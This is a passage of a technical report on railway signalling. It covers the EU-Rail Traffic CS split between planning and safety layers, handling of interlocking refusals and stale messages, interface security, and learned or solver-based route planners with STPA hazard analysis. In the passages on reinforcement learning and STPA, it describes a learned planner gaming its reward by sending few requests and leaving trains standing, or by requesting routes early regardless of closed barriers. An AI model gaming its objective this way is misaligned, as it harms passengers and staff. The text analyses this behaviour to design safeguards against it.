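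Europe's Rail (EU-Rail), the European Union's rail research partnership, has taken this further in its Traffic Control and Supervision (Traffic CS) design for standard European signalling. A TMS sends the operational plan to a Plan Execution System (PES), which is the plan execution layer. The PES sends requests to the European Trackside Protection System (ETPS), which does the safety work of both the interlocking and the radio block centre. The ETPS checks each request and, if it passes, grants a movement permission, which reserves track for one train. It then derives the train's movement authority from that permission.

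In *Traffic CS*, Golebniak, Kemkemer and colleagues (2025) explain that this split follows from a decision to give the ETPS all the safety-critical functions and as little else as possible. For example, a conventional interlocking that receives a request for A1 moves the west points itself, whereas the ETPS moves them only on request from the PES. The ETPS refuses any movement permission over the points until they are in the right position.

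| Function | Conventional interlocking with ETCS | Traffic CS |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing each train's path and order | TMS or signaller | TMS |
| Moving the points | Interlocking, as part of setting a route | PES requests each movement, ETPS checks it and carries it out |
| Locking the path | Interlocking, without reference to a particular train | ETPS, for a named train |
| Sending the movement authority | Radio block centre, which works out which route belongs to which train | ETPS |
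| Restricting trains to a list of movements | Interlocking | Optional setting |
| Keeping opposing trains off the same track | Interlocking | TMS, while ETPS prevents overlapping permissions |

Golebniak and colleagues rejected three alternatives. The first was to let a movement request also move the points, as it does today. This would have been a clearer step from existing systems but would have kept a function in the ETPS that does not need to be there. They noted that the PES could accept conventional route requests from a TMS instead. The second was a system with fixed track sections and a route-setting interface, which they dropped largely because they lacked the staff time to specify two systems. The third was to let each supplier define its own format for layout data, which would have made that data harder for the subsystems to share.

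EU-Rail's *Traffic CS Technical Design Decisions* (2026), a May draft for a June steering group meeting, keeps the split but gives the safety system a larger role in two places. In the 2025 concept, the PES could restrict trains to movements between fixed start and end points. The draft lets an infrastructure manager load a list of permitted paths into the ETPS itself, which then rejects any other path. This restores part of the protection a control table gives.

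In the draft, the ETPS is also responsible for finding flank protection. From each place where another vehicle could run into the side of the train, the ETPS searches outwards along the track until it finds something that would keep that vehicle from reaching the train, such as points set to divert it. The PES moves points into protecting positions beforehand. It can also name points that must stay free for other trains, and the ETPS then searches beyond them. If the search fails, the ETPS refuses the request, unless the railway has set a speed, typically around 40 km/h, below which it accepts the risk.

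The draft was still under review. One reviewer withheld approval for lack of time to study it, and another approved it on condition that a later safety demonstration supports the architecture.

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has studied dividing the functions by location, with local units setting routes autonomously. A unit that controlled only the passing loop, without information from beyond it, could let in one train too many and cause the kind of safe deadlock described earlier. To prevent this, the units would have to follow a common plan or exchange information with their neighbours.

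### Arguments for and against a small safety layer

The main argument for a small safety layer is that SIL 4 software is expensive to develop and change. Chadwick, Golebniak and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic CS System Concept*, expect a smaller ETPS to allow a stable safety case that suppliers can reuse from one site to the next. Golebniak and colleagues want authorities to approve the logic once, on the basis that it is safe on any layout if its data are correct. Adding a siding would then mean changing only the data.

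These benefits depend little on whether the planner is learned. A railway can also retrain a planner above a conventional interlocking without changing the interlocking.

The objections concern the functions moved out of the safety system. Chadwick and colleagues acknowledge that routes also define which movements a signalling system supports. Without routes, any movement on the layout is possible in principle, including some that existing systems exclude, possibly for safety reasons. Basic-integrity functions would then have to exclude movements that SIL 4 systems exclude today, and Chadwick and colleagues say risk assessments must determine whether this is acceptable.

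Suppose an eastbound and a westbound train are approaching the passing loop and the planner mistakenly assigns both to track 1. A conventional interlocking that has granted A1 refuses B1. The ETPS without a list of paths could let both trains enter track 1 from opposite ends if each permission ended short of the middle, since the two permissions would not overlap. The trains would not collide, but they would stop face to face and block the line until one reversed.

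The optional list of paths can prevent this. The draft lets reserved paths overlap only if they run in the same direction. If the list contains only paths that cover the whole of track 1, the ETPS has to refuse the second train.

The System Concept raises three further objections. Removing functions makes it harder to present the new system as a development of existing ones, so the safety case may need more work and deeper analysis. Engineers today derive and check the locking conditions before use, whereas the ETPS would derive them from the track layout while trains are running, so it would need a new method of testing. The PES also needs its own version of much of the safety logic, because frequent refusals could overload the ETPS.

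That duplicate does not have to meet safety requirements, since the ETPS makes the final decision, but the two versions have to stay consistent. In the 2026 draft, the PES still applies the safety rules when it prepares a request, and the ETPS then applies them again. If a supplier updates the rules in only one of the two systems, the PES will start sending requests that the ETPS refuses, or stop sending requests that the ETPS would grant.

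For a project that aims to introduce a learned planner, the objections outweigh the benefits. Such a planner can produce combinations of movements that no timetable writer would have considered, and a fixed list of routes excludes many of them at SIL 4. A railway that still wants a small safety layer to reduce costs should load the list of permitted paths and repeat the six-step test from the previous section for every function it moves out of the interlocking.

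### The messages for one train

The following sequence is based on Traffic CS and starts with the eastbound train approaching signal A and the loop empty. In a pure ETCS Level 2 system, a marker board would replace signal A.

1. **Plan.** The TMS sends a plan in which the eastbound train enters track 1 at 10:04 and the westbound train enters track 2 at 10:06. The PES checks that the plan is feasible, for example that it contains no stop where stopping is forbidden, and accepts or rejects it.
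2. **Timed request for the points.** The PES asks for the west points in the normal position. The ETPS checks that no train occupies them and no permission includes them, and then commands them to move.
3. **Timed request for the path.** When the points report normal, the PES requests a movement permission for the eastbound train from signal A to the end of track 1. The request includes the intended speed.
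4. **Check and lock.** The ETPS compares the request with the current positions of trains and points, the permissions it has already granted and any restrictions. If the request passes, the ETPS locks the path for this train. Otherwise it sends back a reason and changes nothing.
5. **Authority.** The ETPS sends the movement authority to the train.
6. **Status report.** As the train moves, the ETPS releases the track behind it and reports each change to the PES, which informs the TMS. When the train has arrived, the PES reports that this part of the plan is complete.

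With a conventional interlocking, steps 2 and 3 are a single request for A1, and the radio block centre or a signal gives the authority.

The timing of the requests matters because a late one makes the train brake. Suppose the train runs at 30 metres per second and needs about 640 metres to stop. Allow 10 seconds for the points to move, 5 for checks and messages, and 10 for warning the driver and other delays:

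```
latest request = braking distance + speed × time needed
               = 640 m + 30 m/s × (10 s + 5 s + 10 s)
               = 1,390 m before signal A
```

Requesting much earlier also has a cost, because A1 locks out A2, B1, W1 and W2 for as long as it is set.

If the TMS fails, the PES can continue with its existing plans, according to Chadwick and colleagues, but it receives no new ones to resolve conflicts. Suppose the plan makes a westbound train wait in the loop for the eastbound train. The eastbound train is now 20 minutes late and has not yet left the previous station, so the westbound train could go first, but the old plan still holds it in the loop. Each plan therefore needs a time limit, after which the PES hands the trains over to a signaller.

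### What a refusal means

A refusal means the safety system did not carry out the request at that moment. It doesn't show that the plan is wrong, because the same request may succeed a minute later. In Traffic CS, a refusal leaves all existing permissions unchanged, and the ETPS reports the reason to the PES, which needs it to choose its next step. The reasons in this table follow from the checks that EU-Rail describes.

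| Reason for refusal | Example on the passing loop | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Another train has the path | B1 while A1 is set | Wait for the release, or ask the planner for another track |
| Points not yet in position | Path to track 1 while the west points are moving | Repeat once after they report normal |
| Points locked or occupied | West points to reverse while A1 is set | Wait for the release |
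| No contact with the points | The west points stop reporting | Inform the signaller and stop planning trains over them |
| Restriction in force | Track 1 closed for maintenance | Make a new plan |
| No flank protection | An unidentified vehicle stands on track 2 | Make a new plan, or request a lower speed if the railway allows it |
| Path not on the permitted list | Path that ends halfway along track 1 | Report a fault in the software or data |

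A refusal without a reason would force the PES to treat all of these cases alike. The PES might repeat a request that cannot succeed until the maintenance ends, or reroute a train when the points needed only three more seconds.

A missing answer does not mean that the safety system refused the request. The system may have granted it and the reply may have been lost, so the PES must check the latest status report before repeating the request or trying another route.

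Refusing a restriction can leave people unprotected, unlike refusing a route. The ETPS refuses a requested track closure if a train already has a conflicting permission, so maintenance staff must stay off the track until the ETPS reports the closure as fully active. In an emergency, an operator can instead send what EU-Rail calls a demand, which makes the ETPS create the restriction at once, refuse new conflicting permissions and act against existing ones, for example by sending an emergency stop.

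### Outdated, repeated and late messages

The PES works from status reports, so its information is always slightly out of date. For example, it may still show track 1 as clear two seconds after a vehicle has entered. A request for that track is harmless because the ETPS decides from its own current information and refuses it. The six-step test requires that the request not supply facts such as "track 1 is clear".

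The ETPS must also guard against outdated information from the track. While points are moving, it treats both positions as unusable. It does the same if it loses contact with them, whatever position they last reported. If a train stops communicating, the ETPS keeps treating the track under it as occupied.

Until a standard exists, each project will have to write its own detailed rules for handling repeated and late messages. In 2025 Chadwick and colleagues put the interface between the PES and the ETPS in their lowest maturity class, which covers interfaces with at most a general or high-level specification. Each request should carry at least a unique number, the train's identity, the version of the plan and an expiry time.

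Without an expiry time, an old request can disrupt a new plan. Suppose a network fault delays the request for A1, and the planner then reassigns the eastbound train to track 2. If the request for A1 arrives before the request for A2, a conventional interlocking grants A1 because it is safe, then refuses A2. If the train is already close, cancelling A1 may take minutes.

The unique number lets the receiver recognise and discard a duplicate request. Without it, if a copy of the request for A1 arrives after the eastbound train has passed and the interlocking has released the route, the interlocking may set A1 again. Golebniak and colleagues point out that today's interlockings set routes without reference to a particular train. The next eastbound train could then run into track 1, which may not suit it, instead of its planned track 2.

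A conventional interlocking usually uses none of these four items. In that case, the plan execution layer, or a simple gateway between it and the interlocking, has to discard expired and repeated requests.

### Withdrawing a granted route

If the planner moves the eastbound train to track 2 after the interlocking has granted A1, the plan execution layer must ask the interlocking to withdraw A1, wait until it reports the release, and only then request A2. Until that report arrives, the layer must assume that the train will go to track 1.

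A conventional interlocking uses approach locking and a timer for this. With ETCS, the trackside system can instead send the train a request to shorten its movement authority, a procedure called cooperative shortening. The onboard computer accepts only if the train can still stop before the new end of authority. If it accepts, the safety system can release the points without waiting for a timer. If it rejects the request, A1 stays in force and the planner has to find a new solution with the train on track 1.

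The interface therefore needs three possible replies to a withdrawal request: released, waiting and declined. A planner that assumes track is released as soon as it sends the request will plan other trains over track that is still locked.

Sometimes the safety system has to act without a request. If the west points stop reporting their position while the eastbound train has permission to cross them, the ETPS can send the train an emergency stop. The planner receives notice of this only in the status report, and has to replan around a train that may be standing on the points.

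### Request limits and permitted commands

A planner can disrupt traffic even if all its requests are safe. In the 2026 draft, points that are already moving still accept a command to reverse. If the planner alternated between tracks 1 and 2 every few seconds, the west points could keep moving back and forth and never be ready for a train. The plan execution layer should therefore let each set of points finish its movement and enforce a minimum time before it moves again.

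Repeated requests after a refusal also need a limit. If the westbound train waits two minutes for track 1 and the plan execution layer requests B1 every second, the interlocking refuses about 120 requests. If the layer instead waits for the report that track 1 is free, one request is enough. These limits belong in conventional software outside the planner, so that retraining cannot change them.

The channel from the planner should carry only commands that the safety system checks. Chadwick and colleagues separate three kinds of operator command in a similar way:

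- Requests to move points or reserve a path go through the PES, and the ETPS checks them like any other request.
- Commands such as overriding points or resetting an axle counter rely on the operator's own check, so they need a direct connection with a safety protocol.
- Emergency commands, such as stopping all trains in an area, also go directly to the ETPS, because they must take effect quickly.

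A learned planner should have no access to commands that rely on a person's check, such as resetting an axle counter. If the interface has no message for such a command, an error in the planner cannot send one.

Removing restrictions needs particular care. Ending a track closure lets trains back in, so it is in effect a permission, and the ETPS may be unable to detect that staff are still on the track. In the 2025 concept, the PES could control only restrictions that were not relevant to safety. The 2026 draft also lets the PES create and delete recurring restrictions on a schedule, for example to protect people working near a track during set hours. A railway can specify that only a signaller may delete a given restriction. This setting is optional, but it should be compulsory for any restriction that protects people.

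The draft also lets an operator place an area under manual operation, after which the ETPS rejects automatic requests for that area. This works even if the planner or the PES has failed, because the ETPS enforces it.

### Interface security

An intruder who takes over the planner can send any message the planner can. If the channel carries only requests that the interlocking checks, the intruder can delay trains and block stations, but the interlocking still refuses conflicting movements. If the same network connection also gives access to override commands or to the interlocking's data, the intruder can bypass those checks. Security therefore depends on separating the request channel from that access, as well as on preventing intrusion.

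In Traffic CS, each subsystem must identify itself before it can join the network. Subsystems use digital certificates to confirm each other's identity, a separate service authenticates human users, and all subsystems log security events. These measures can show that a request came from the PES, but not that the plan behind it was sound, because a manipulated planner would still send its plans through an authenticated connection.

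The clock also needs protection, because the PES uses synchronised time to decide when to send requests. If an attacker set the PES clock five minutes fast, every request would go out five minutes early. Each request might be safe on its own, but together they would lock routes long before trains needed them.

The connection that delivers software and layout data is the most sensitive, because it can change the checks themselves. Traffic CS requires the receiving subsystem to verify that such data are authentic and unaltered. A project should also prevent the computers used to train or update the planner from writing to this connection. Otherwise a fault or an intrusion on the planning side could change the checks meant to contain it.

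## Making the planner propose routes that can be executed

The interlocking prevents unsafe movements by refusing requests, but a refusal does not give the planner a better plan. A planner that proposes routes without predicting whether the interlocking will refuse them will run trains late, even if nothing unsafe happens. To avoid these delays, the planner needs a model of the railway that predicts which requests the interlocking will grant and how each granted request will change the state of the railway.

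### The cost of relying on refusals

In the earlier timing example, the plan execution layer had to request a route while the train was at least 1,390 metres from signal A so that the train, running at 30 metres per second, would not have to brake. Suppose it sends the request at exactly that distance, the interlocking refuses, and the planner takes 20 seconds to choose another track. The train is now 790 metres from the signal. Checking and setting the new route takes another 15 seconds, in which the train would cover 450 metres. The train needs 640 metres to stop, so the driver has to brake before the signal clears.

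A planner also learns nothing from refusals about safe mistakes, such as requesting the wrong track, because the interlocking grants those requests.

Conventional automatic route setting shows how staff respond to automation they do not trust. *Intelligent Decision-Making on the Use of Support Commands in Automatic Route Setting* (2026) analysed 62 Czech stations. Commands to set train routes made up 53 per cent of all interlocking operations, but the automatic function issued only 43 per cent of those commands. Staff used it more at stations near the edge of the controlled area, where the software can handle a train's whole departure, and less at stations further from the edge. Personal attitudes also mattered. One experienced survey respondent avoided the function because it was unreliable.

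### The rescheduling problem

When trains run late, the planner has to choose each train's path, its place in the order at every shared piece of track, and its times. Researchers often write this as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables can take only whole values. The version below simplifies the one that Lindenmaier, Lövétei and Aradi (2022), in *Efficient Real-time Rail Traffic Optimization*, build on. It has four kinds of variable:

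```
x[t,p]   = 1 if train t takes path p, otherwise 0
y[t,u,s] = 1 if train t uses section s before train u, otherwise 0
e[t,s]   = time at which train t enters section s
D[t]     = delay of train t when it leaves the area (never below 0)
```

The solver minimises the total delay, with a weight w for each train's importance:

```
minimise      sum of w[t] · D[t] over all trains

one path:     sum of x[t,p] over all paths p = 1
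running time: e[t,next section] ≥ e[t,s] + running time of t on s
delay:        D[t] ≥ actual exit time − scheduled exit time
```

A train needs a section for longer than it occupies it. The reservation starts some seconds before the train arrives, to allow for setting the route, and ends some seconds after its rear has left. Write start[t,s] and end[t,s] for these two times, and h for any further headway (the minimum gap between trains) that the railway requires. If trains t and u both use section s, one of them has to wait for the other:

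```
start[u,s] ≥ end[t,s] + h − M · (1 − y[t,u,s])
start[t,s] ≥ end[u,s] + h − M · y[t,u,s]
```

M is a very large number, such as 100,000 seconds. If y is 1, train t goes first. The first line then makes u wait until t has released the section, while M makes the second line true whatever the times are. If y is 0, u goes first, and the second line makes t wait while M makes the first line true. A full model adds similar terms that switch off both lines when either train takes a path that avoids the section.

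Suppose a freight train on track 1 of the passing loop is due to hold the east line from 10:08 to 10:14, and a faster passenger train on track 2 is due to hold it from 10:10 to 10:14. With h at zero, sending the freight train first delays the passenger train by four minutes, while the reverse order delays the freight train by six. With equal weights, the solver sends the freight train first. If the passenger train's delay counts double, the weighted delays are eight and six minutes, so the solver sends the passenger train first.

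The number of such choices makes planning difficult. If 40 trains share one section, they form 780 pairs, each with its own order variable. Lindenmaier and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. This is the main reason for adding learned components, which can narrow the search or propose a plan directly.

### Three tests of a plan

A plan is acceptable if the interlocking would grant each request when it arrives. It is completable if every train can reach its destination. It is good if it causes little delay compared with the alternatives.

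| Plan | Acceptable | Completable | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| An eastbound and a westbound train enter track 1 from opposite ends | No | No | No |
| Two eastbound trains fill the loop while a westbound train waits at signal B | Yes | No | No |
| An eastbound train waits 20 minutes in the loop for a late westbound train that has not left the next station | Yes | Yes | No |
| An eastbound train enters track 1, a westbound train enters track 2, and both continue | Yes | Yes | Yes |

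The interlocking checks only whether a request is acceptable, and it checks one request at a time. A developer who measures a planner by the share of its requests that are granted would see no fault in the second plan until traffic had stopped.

### How safe grants lead to a deadlock

In this example, trains X and Y are eastbound and train Z is westbound. The loop is empty, and Z is already on the east line.

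1. The plan execution layer requests A1 for X. Track 1 is clear and no conflicting route is set, so the interlocking grants it. X stops at signal E1 because Z is on the east line.
2. Y arrives at signal A, and the layer requests A2. The interlocking has released A1 by now and track 2 is clear, so it grants this request too.
3. Z reaches signal B, and the three trains are in the safe deadlock described earlier.

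Staff will have to reverse one of the trains. The mistake was the request for A2, which the interlocking had no reason to refuse. If the planner had held Y at signal A, this sequence would have worked:

```
B2 for Z   →  the east line is clear
E1 for X   →  track 1 is clear
A1 for Y   →  the west line is clear
W2 for Z   →  Z continues west
```

Y can then follow X when the east line is clear again.

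A planner can find this out by searching, before it sends a request, for a sequence of later grants that would let every train finish. If it finds none, it holds the request back. Computer scientists call this test the banker's algorithm. The search has to include every train that has already entered a single-track section leading to the loop. If it covered only the next ten minutes and Z was twelve minutes away, the planner would approve A2 and cause the deadlock.

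A fixed resource-allocation rule needs no search. Every two-track loop has one place for an eastbound train and one for a westbound train, and no train may enter a single-track section until the planner has reserved its place in the next loop. Under this rule, Y would have waited at the previous station because X held the eastbound place.

The rule prevents deadlock because the eastbound train furthest ahead will always be able to move on. No other eastbound train can hold the place in the next loop, and any train on the line before that loop already has a place to go, so the line will clear. Once the lead train moves, the one behind it can follow. This assumes that the stations at both ends of the line can always take another train.

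The rule also forbids some harmless plans. For example, a fast eastbound train could not overtake a slow one in the loop, even if no westbound train were due for an hour. Look-ahead would allow the overtaking, so it makes better use of the track if the planner has time to search.

### Masking and training in simulation

A mask is a shield that limits the planner's choices in advance. If the mask matches the control table, each step will be acceptable, but the plan may still be impossible to complete. In the deadlock example, a mask based only on the control table would have allowed A2. Adding the rule about reserved places to the mask would exclude A2.

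Developers can also train the planner with reinforcement learning against a simulated interlocking. The planner loses reward for every minute of delay, so it can learn to avoid deadlocks. However, a planner that does well in training may still produce a plan that can't be completed in a situation it hasn't encountered. If the penalty is large for refused requests and small for delays, the planner can score well by sending few requests and leaving trains standing.

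Much of this research uses Flatland, a simplified railway simulator that European railway operators launched with a series of competitions. Flatland divides the track into cells that each hold one train. A planner trained in it can encounter deadlocks, but never an overlap or approach locking. Search-based software with no learned policy won the 2020 competition. AI4REALNET, an EU research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic, also uses Flatland for its railway experiments. *Self-organizing railway traffic management* (Naldini, Oddi and colleagues, 2026) argues that learned methods appeal less to railways because they don't guarantee feasible plans and their decisions are hard to explain. The first objection is weaker if another component ensures that the plans are feasible.

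### Repairing a learned proposal with a solver

Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to choose platforms and times directly. In *Learning-Enhanced Reduce—Repair—Refine—Optimize Framework for Real-Time Train Platforming*, Haque, Sehmisch and colleagues (2026) use learned models only to predict which scheduled routes trains can keep after a disruption. A conventional solver then makes the plan.

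The test used a German station with eight platform tracks and up to about 45 trains an hour. The timetable uses 72 of the station's 125 routes. Each of the 72 has its own learned model, which predicts whether all the trains scheduled on that route will keep it. The framework then works in four steps.

1. **Reduce.** If a model predicts that a route will stay in use, the framework fixes the trains to it, which leaves fewer choices for the solver.
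2. **Repair.** If the fixed choices leave no feasible plan, the solver finds the smallest number of them to release. It keeps all the original constraints on track use and timing.
3. **Refine.** After finding a first plan, the framework releases the choices for trains that the plan cancels or delays, and for trains that interact with them.
4. **Optimise.** The solver improves the plan, repeating the refinement, until 180 seconds have passed since the start.

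Haque and colleagues tested the framework on 226 simulated disruptions that the models had not seen, all at the same station. In 77 of them, wrong predictions left no feasible plan. Repair fixed this by releasing an average of 2.9 choices.

The number of wrong predictions was a poor indicator of whether repair was needed. Repair was needed in 27 of the 47 disruptions with one wrongly fixed choice, but in only 13 of the 48 with seven or more. Three routes accounted for 80 per cent of releases. Developers therefore have to judge such a model by the finished plans, since its average accuracy is a poor measure of their feasibility.

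After 180 seconds, the framework had produced a better plan than the same solver without learned restrictions in 56.7 per cent of the disruptions and a worse one in 16.9 per cent. Among the 128 hardest disruptions, its plan was better in 77.4 per cent. Much of this advantage disappeared when the unrestricted solver ran for an hour. In those hard cases, the framework's 180-second plan matched the unrestricted solver's one-hour plan in 28.1 per cent of cases and came within 5 per cent of it in another 19.5 per cent.

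The framework also found a feasible plan for every disruption, typically within five seconds. A rule-based method was faster, averaging under one second, but found no plan in ten cases. For a railway that wants to use machine learning now, the framework is the most convincing of the designs compared here, because a wrong prediction makes the computation longer or adds train delay, but the solver still enforces every constraint in its model.

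### Planning with explicit rules

Symbolic planning needs no training. Engineers describe each possible action with its conditions and effects, and a search program combines the actions into a timed plan that reaches a stated goal. If the goal is for every train to arrive, a valid plan cannot end in a deadlock.

*A Temporal Planning Framework for Disruption Aware Dynamic Route Optimization* (Ray, Noor and Siddiqui, 2026) describes ten such actions. For example, a train may drive to the next location on the network only if the track is free when it starts and the destination stays free until it arrives. In one example, two trains meet at a station with two tracks. One finishes boarding at minute 53, and the plan holds it until minute 71, when the other train has arrived and the points have moved.

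Ray and colleagues generated 200 problems with up to 120 trains. Half of the problems included disruptions such as blocked tracks and engine failures. Two existing planning programs each solved 199, and a separate validator confirmed that all the plans obeyed the rules. The largest disrupted problem exhausted the computer's 8 gigabytes of memory.

Speed and plan quality are less certain. The slowest solved problem took more than 13 minutes, which is too long for a planner that has to react every few minutes. The programs stop at the first valid plan, and Ray and colleagues did not compare the delays with those of any other rescheduling method. Their model assumes trains run at constant speed and the length of every disruption is known in advance. Ray and colleagues say real use would need another layer between the plan and the traffic management system to check that the two agree.

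The validator may be more useful to a learned planner than the search programs are. As in Sha's sorting example, a project could let a learned planner make proposals and use the validator to reject any that are invalid.

### Merging local proposals

Dividing the traffic among several planners makes each one's problem smaller, but their plans may not fit together. Naldini and colleagues gave every train its own planning program. Every five minutes, each program identifies the trains that its own train might conflict with in the next 15 minutes and computes a plan for that group. The programs for neighbouring trains exchange plans and change their choices until these are compatible. The control centre then merges the results.

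Merging needs a global check because each train's software plans as if trains outside its group will keep their current paths. If two distant trains both change paths, their new paths may use the same section at the same time. The control centre checks for these overlaps and uses a solver to repair them.

The software uses optimisation instead of learned models, but the same check would work for learned proposals. Naldini and colleagues tested it in simulation on a 60-kilometre line in northern Italy, in 35 scenarios with 93 trains each. They compressed the timetable because the real one left little room for improvement. These are the average changes in total delay:

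| Compared with | Change in total delay |
|---|---|
| First come, first served | About 28% lower |
| Central solver with three minutes for each plan | About 4% lower |
| Central solver that first narrows each train's choice of paths, also with three minutes | About 2% lower |

A central solver given an hour per plan did slightly better than the self-organising system. Only 3.5 per cent of the merged plans needed repair.

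The gain came mainly from making the problem smaller. A train had about ten neighbours on average, while the central solver had to plan for up to about 40 trains and often ran out of time. This supports dividing the problem, which a central planner could also do.

*Effects of Social Interactions in Self-Organising Railway Traffic Management* (Oddi, Naldini and colleagues, 2026) varied how far ahead the trains looked, in ten scenarios on the same line. Horizons from 5 to 30 minutes gave similar delays, about 5 per cent below those of central control, but longer horizons took more computing time. A short horizon would need more caution on a single-track line, because by the time a conflict is five minutes away, both trains may already have entered the section where they will block each other.

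The table compares the five methods by the tests they secure.

| Method | Acceptable | Completable | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | Yes | Only with look-ahead or a suitable rule | A legal choice can still cause a deadlock |
| Training with a simulated interlocking | Usually | Usually | No guarantee in new situations |
| Solver repair | Yes | Yes, within the period planned | Computing time |
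| Symbolic planning | Yes | Yes, if the goal covers every train | Slow on large networks |
| Central merging with repair | Yes | Yes, within the period planned | Needs a model of the whole area |

Every "yes" holds only if the planner's model matches the real interlocking and the real trains.

### When the planner's model is wrong

Many optimisation models omit some of the interlocking's rules. Haque and colleagues' published formulation, for instance, has no terms for overlaps or flank protection, so the interlocking could still reject a plan that is feasible in their model.

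Lindenmaier and colleagues studied the effect of overlaps. In their full model, a train approaching a stop signal also reserves an overlap, the first track circuit beyond the signal, until enough time has passed for the train to have stopped safely. Overlaps make the problem slower to solve, so they first used a simpler model without them to choose the paths and the order of the trains, then used the full model to set the times.

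In tests on two small simulated networks with three or four trains, the full model was more likely to find no solution when it had to keep both the paths and the order than when it kept only the paths. Repeated attempts sometimes took more time than the simple model had saved. A rule missing from the simple model can therefore make the chosen order unworkable, and a planner cannot correct this by adding a few seconds to each planned time.

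If the planner's model is too permissive, the interlocking refuses some of its requests and the refusals appear in the records, but if the model is too strict, trains wait unnecessarily and there is no refusal to explain the delay. To find both kinds of error, engineers can send the same requests, in the same simulated situations, to the planner's model and to an interlocking simulator that uses the real station data. They then investigate every request where the results differ.

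The trains can also differ from the model. Goverde (2025), in *Aligning railway traffic management and automatic train operation*, points out that two trains with the same departure and arrival times may run at different speeds in between. One may accelerate hard and then coast, while another holds a steady lower speed. The planner may not know a train's exact composition either. A "conflict-free" plan therefore guarantees only that some way of driving the trains avoids conflicts.

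Goverde's remedy is a train path envelope, a list of places with a time window for passing each one. Software calculates how early and how late each train could run under different driving styles. Where two trains could get too close, it adds a timing point to keep the second train back. On a 50-kilometre Dutch line, two extra timing points were enough. In a simulation with automatic driving, no conflicts occurred, although some trains passed intermediate points more than a minute earlier or later than planned. A learned planner's output should therefore include time windows that the trains can meet, as well as their routes and order.

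### Choosing which rules to repeat in the planner

Copying every interlocking rule into the planner would make the planner slow and hard to maintain. A rule is worth copying if it regularly affects which path, order or time is best. Route conflicts, overlaps and release times usually qualify. The time needed to cancel a route usually does too, because a planner that ignores it will change its plans too often.

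The planner has less need to model rare equipment faults than routine interlocking rules. Suppose a missing overlap rule delays 20 trains a day by one minute each, or about ten hours a month in total. If a set of points fails once a month and delays five trains by ten minutes each, the total is only 50 minutes, and a copy of the interlocking's fault detection could not have predicted the failure. For such faults, the planner only needs to respond well to the interlocking's refusal and the reason given for it.

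Generating the planner's model from the interlocking's data keeps the two consistent when the layout changes. It also copies any mistake in that data, such as A1 missing from the control table's row for B1. Agreement between the planner and the interlocking is therefore not evidence that the table is correct.

A planner can compare thousands of options with a simple model that leaves out some rules, then check the best few against the full set before sending any requests. If all of them fail, it should search again with the rules they broke added to the model, because repeating the same search would produce the same unworkable plans.

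## Finding the hazards that the interlocking does not stop

A plan can injure someone even if the interlocking grants every request in it and every train reaches its destination. For example, it may leave a full train standing in a tunnel on a hot day. The control table has no entries for such hazards, so engineers cannot find them by studying it. They have to start from the harm and work back to the requests that could cause it.

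### Applying STPA to a route request

Analysts can find these hazards with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Many older methods identify parts that could fail. STPA also identifies accidents in which every part works as specified, because analysts look for commands that are dangerous in a particular situation. It has four steps.

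1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw who or what controls each part of the system, and what information comes back.
3. For each command, ask when it would be dangerous to give it, not to give it, to give it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or to hold it too long or end it too soon.
4. Find out what could cause each dangerous case, and choose a control for it.

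On the passing loop, the loss is death or injury. Four hazards could lead to it: a train runs on track that does not suit it, a train enters track where people are working, a stationary train or a closed crossing puts people at risk, or a train moves without the interlocking's protection. Commands reach a driver in three ways:

```
planner → plan execution layer → interlocking → signals → driver
signaller → interlocking → signals → driver
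signaller → driver   (spoken or written permission)
```

The third path does not pass through the interlocking, so every check on it depends on people.

Suppose that both loop tracks have platforms, the west line reaches signal A through a tunnel, and a road crosses the east line just beyond the points. The interlocking works as specified, so the analysis leaves out requests it would refuse, such as B1 while A1 is set. The table shows the results for the command "request route".

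| Error | Example | Possible harm | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given when it should not be | A2 for a train too wide for the platform on track 2 | The train hits the platform | Check the train against the route before each request |
| Given when it should not be | E1 while staff work on the east line, protected only by procedure | The train hits staff | Close the track in the interlocking, and let only the signaller reopen it |
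| Not given | No request for A1, although track 1 is free | The train waits in the tunnel and passengers climb out | Alarm after a set waiting time |
| Too early | E1 seven minutes before departure | Pedestrians walk round the closed barriers | Earliest request time for each route |
| Too late | A1 when the train is 500 metres from signal A | The driver brakes for a red signal and may overrun it | Latest request time, 1,390 metres before the signal in the earlier example |
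| Too late | Change from A1 to A2 while passengers wait beside track 1 | Passengers run to the other platform | Last time for changing the track |
| Wrong order | A2 for a second eastbound train before B2 for a westbound one | Deadlock, which staff may resolve with overrides | Look-ahead or reserved places |
| Held too long | E1 for a train that has broken down at the platform | The crossing stays closed | Time limit, then a decision by the signaller |
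| Ended too soon | A1 withdrawn in front of a moving train | The driver brakes hard and may overrun | No withdrawal within braking distance, except in an emergency |

The fourth step often shows that two similar errors need different remedies. A planner trained only to reduce delay may learn to request E1 early whenever no other train needs the track, because an early request delays no train, while a late one might. Closed barriers do not affect its reward. A penalty for closed barriers would make early requests rarer, but a fixed earliest request time in the plan execution layer would rule them out. When the planner requests E1 during track work, it may have acted correctly on a false report that the staff had left, which retraining would not correct.

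The analysis depends on which situations its participants think of, so they should include a signaller, a driver, a track worker and a station manager. Each knows of local dangers that don't appear in the layout data.

### Routes that are permitted but harmful

A conventional interlocking does not check whether a route suits the train, so it will grant A2 to a train that is too wide for the platform or too heavy for a bridge. An electric train sent where there is no overhead line usually just stops, but it may stop in a tunnel or across a junction.

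A learned planner needs a separate check like the validator in Germany's Autopilot for Interlockings project. The plan execution layer should repeat the check just before each request, because staff may have since replaced a locomotive with a heavier one or added wagons. The system must also identify the train correctly. If it has confused two trains, it will compare one train's dimensions with the other's route and approve both.

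Track work can be dangerous even if nobody makes a technical error. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Report on serious railway incident during track works between Bolna and Dunderland* (2024) describes how, on 11 September 2023, someone reported the line clear while three workers with a 22-tonne excavator were still on it. They happened to leave the track barely a minute before a freight train passed, and the line had no technical system that could have detected them. If a planner sent trains as soon as it received such a report, workers might not have that minute. Axle counters do not remove this danger, because a machine may enter the track between two counting points. The workers themselves should therefore have to confirm that they are clear, through a channel the planner cannot write to, before the signaller reopens the track.

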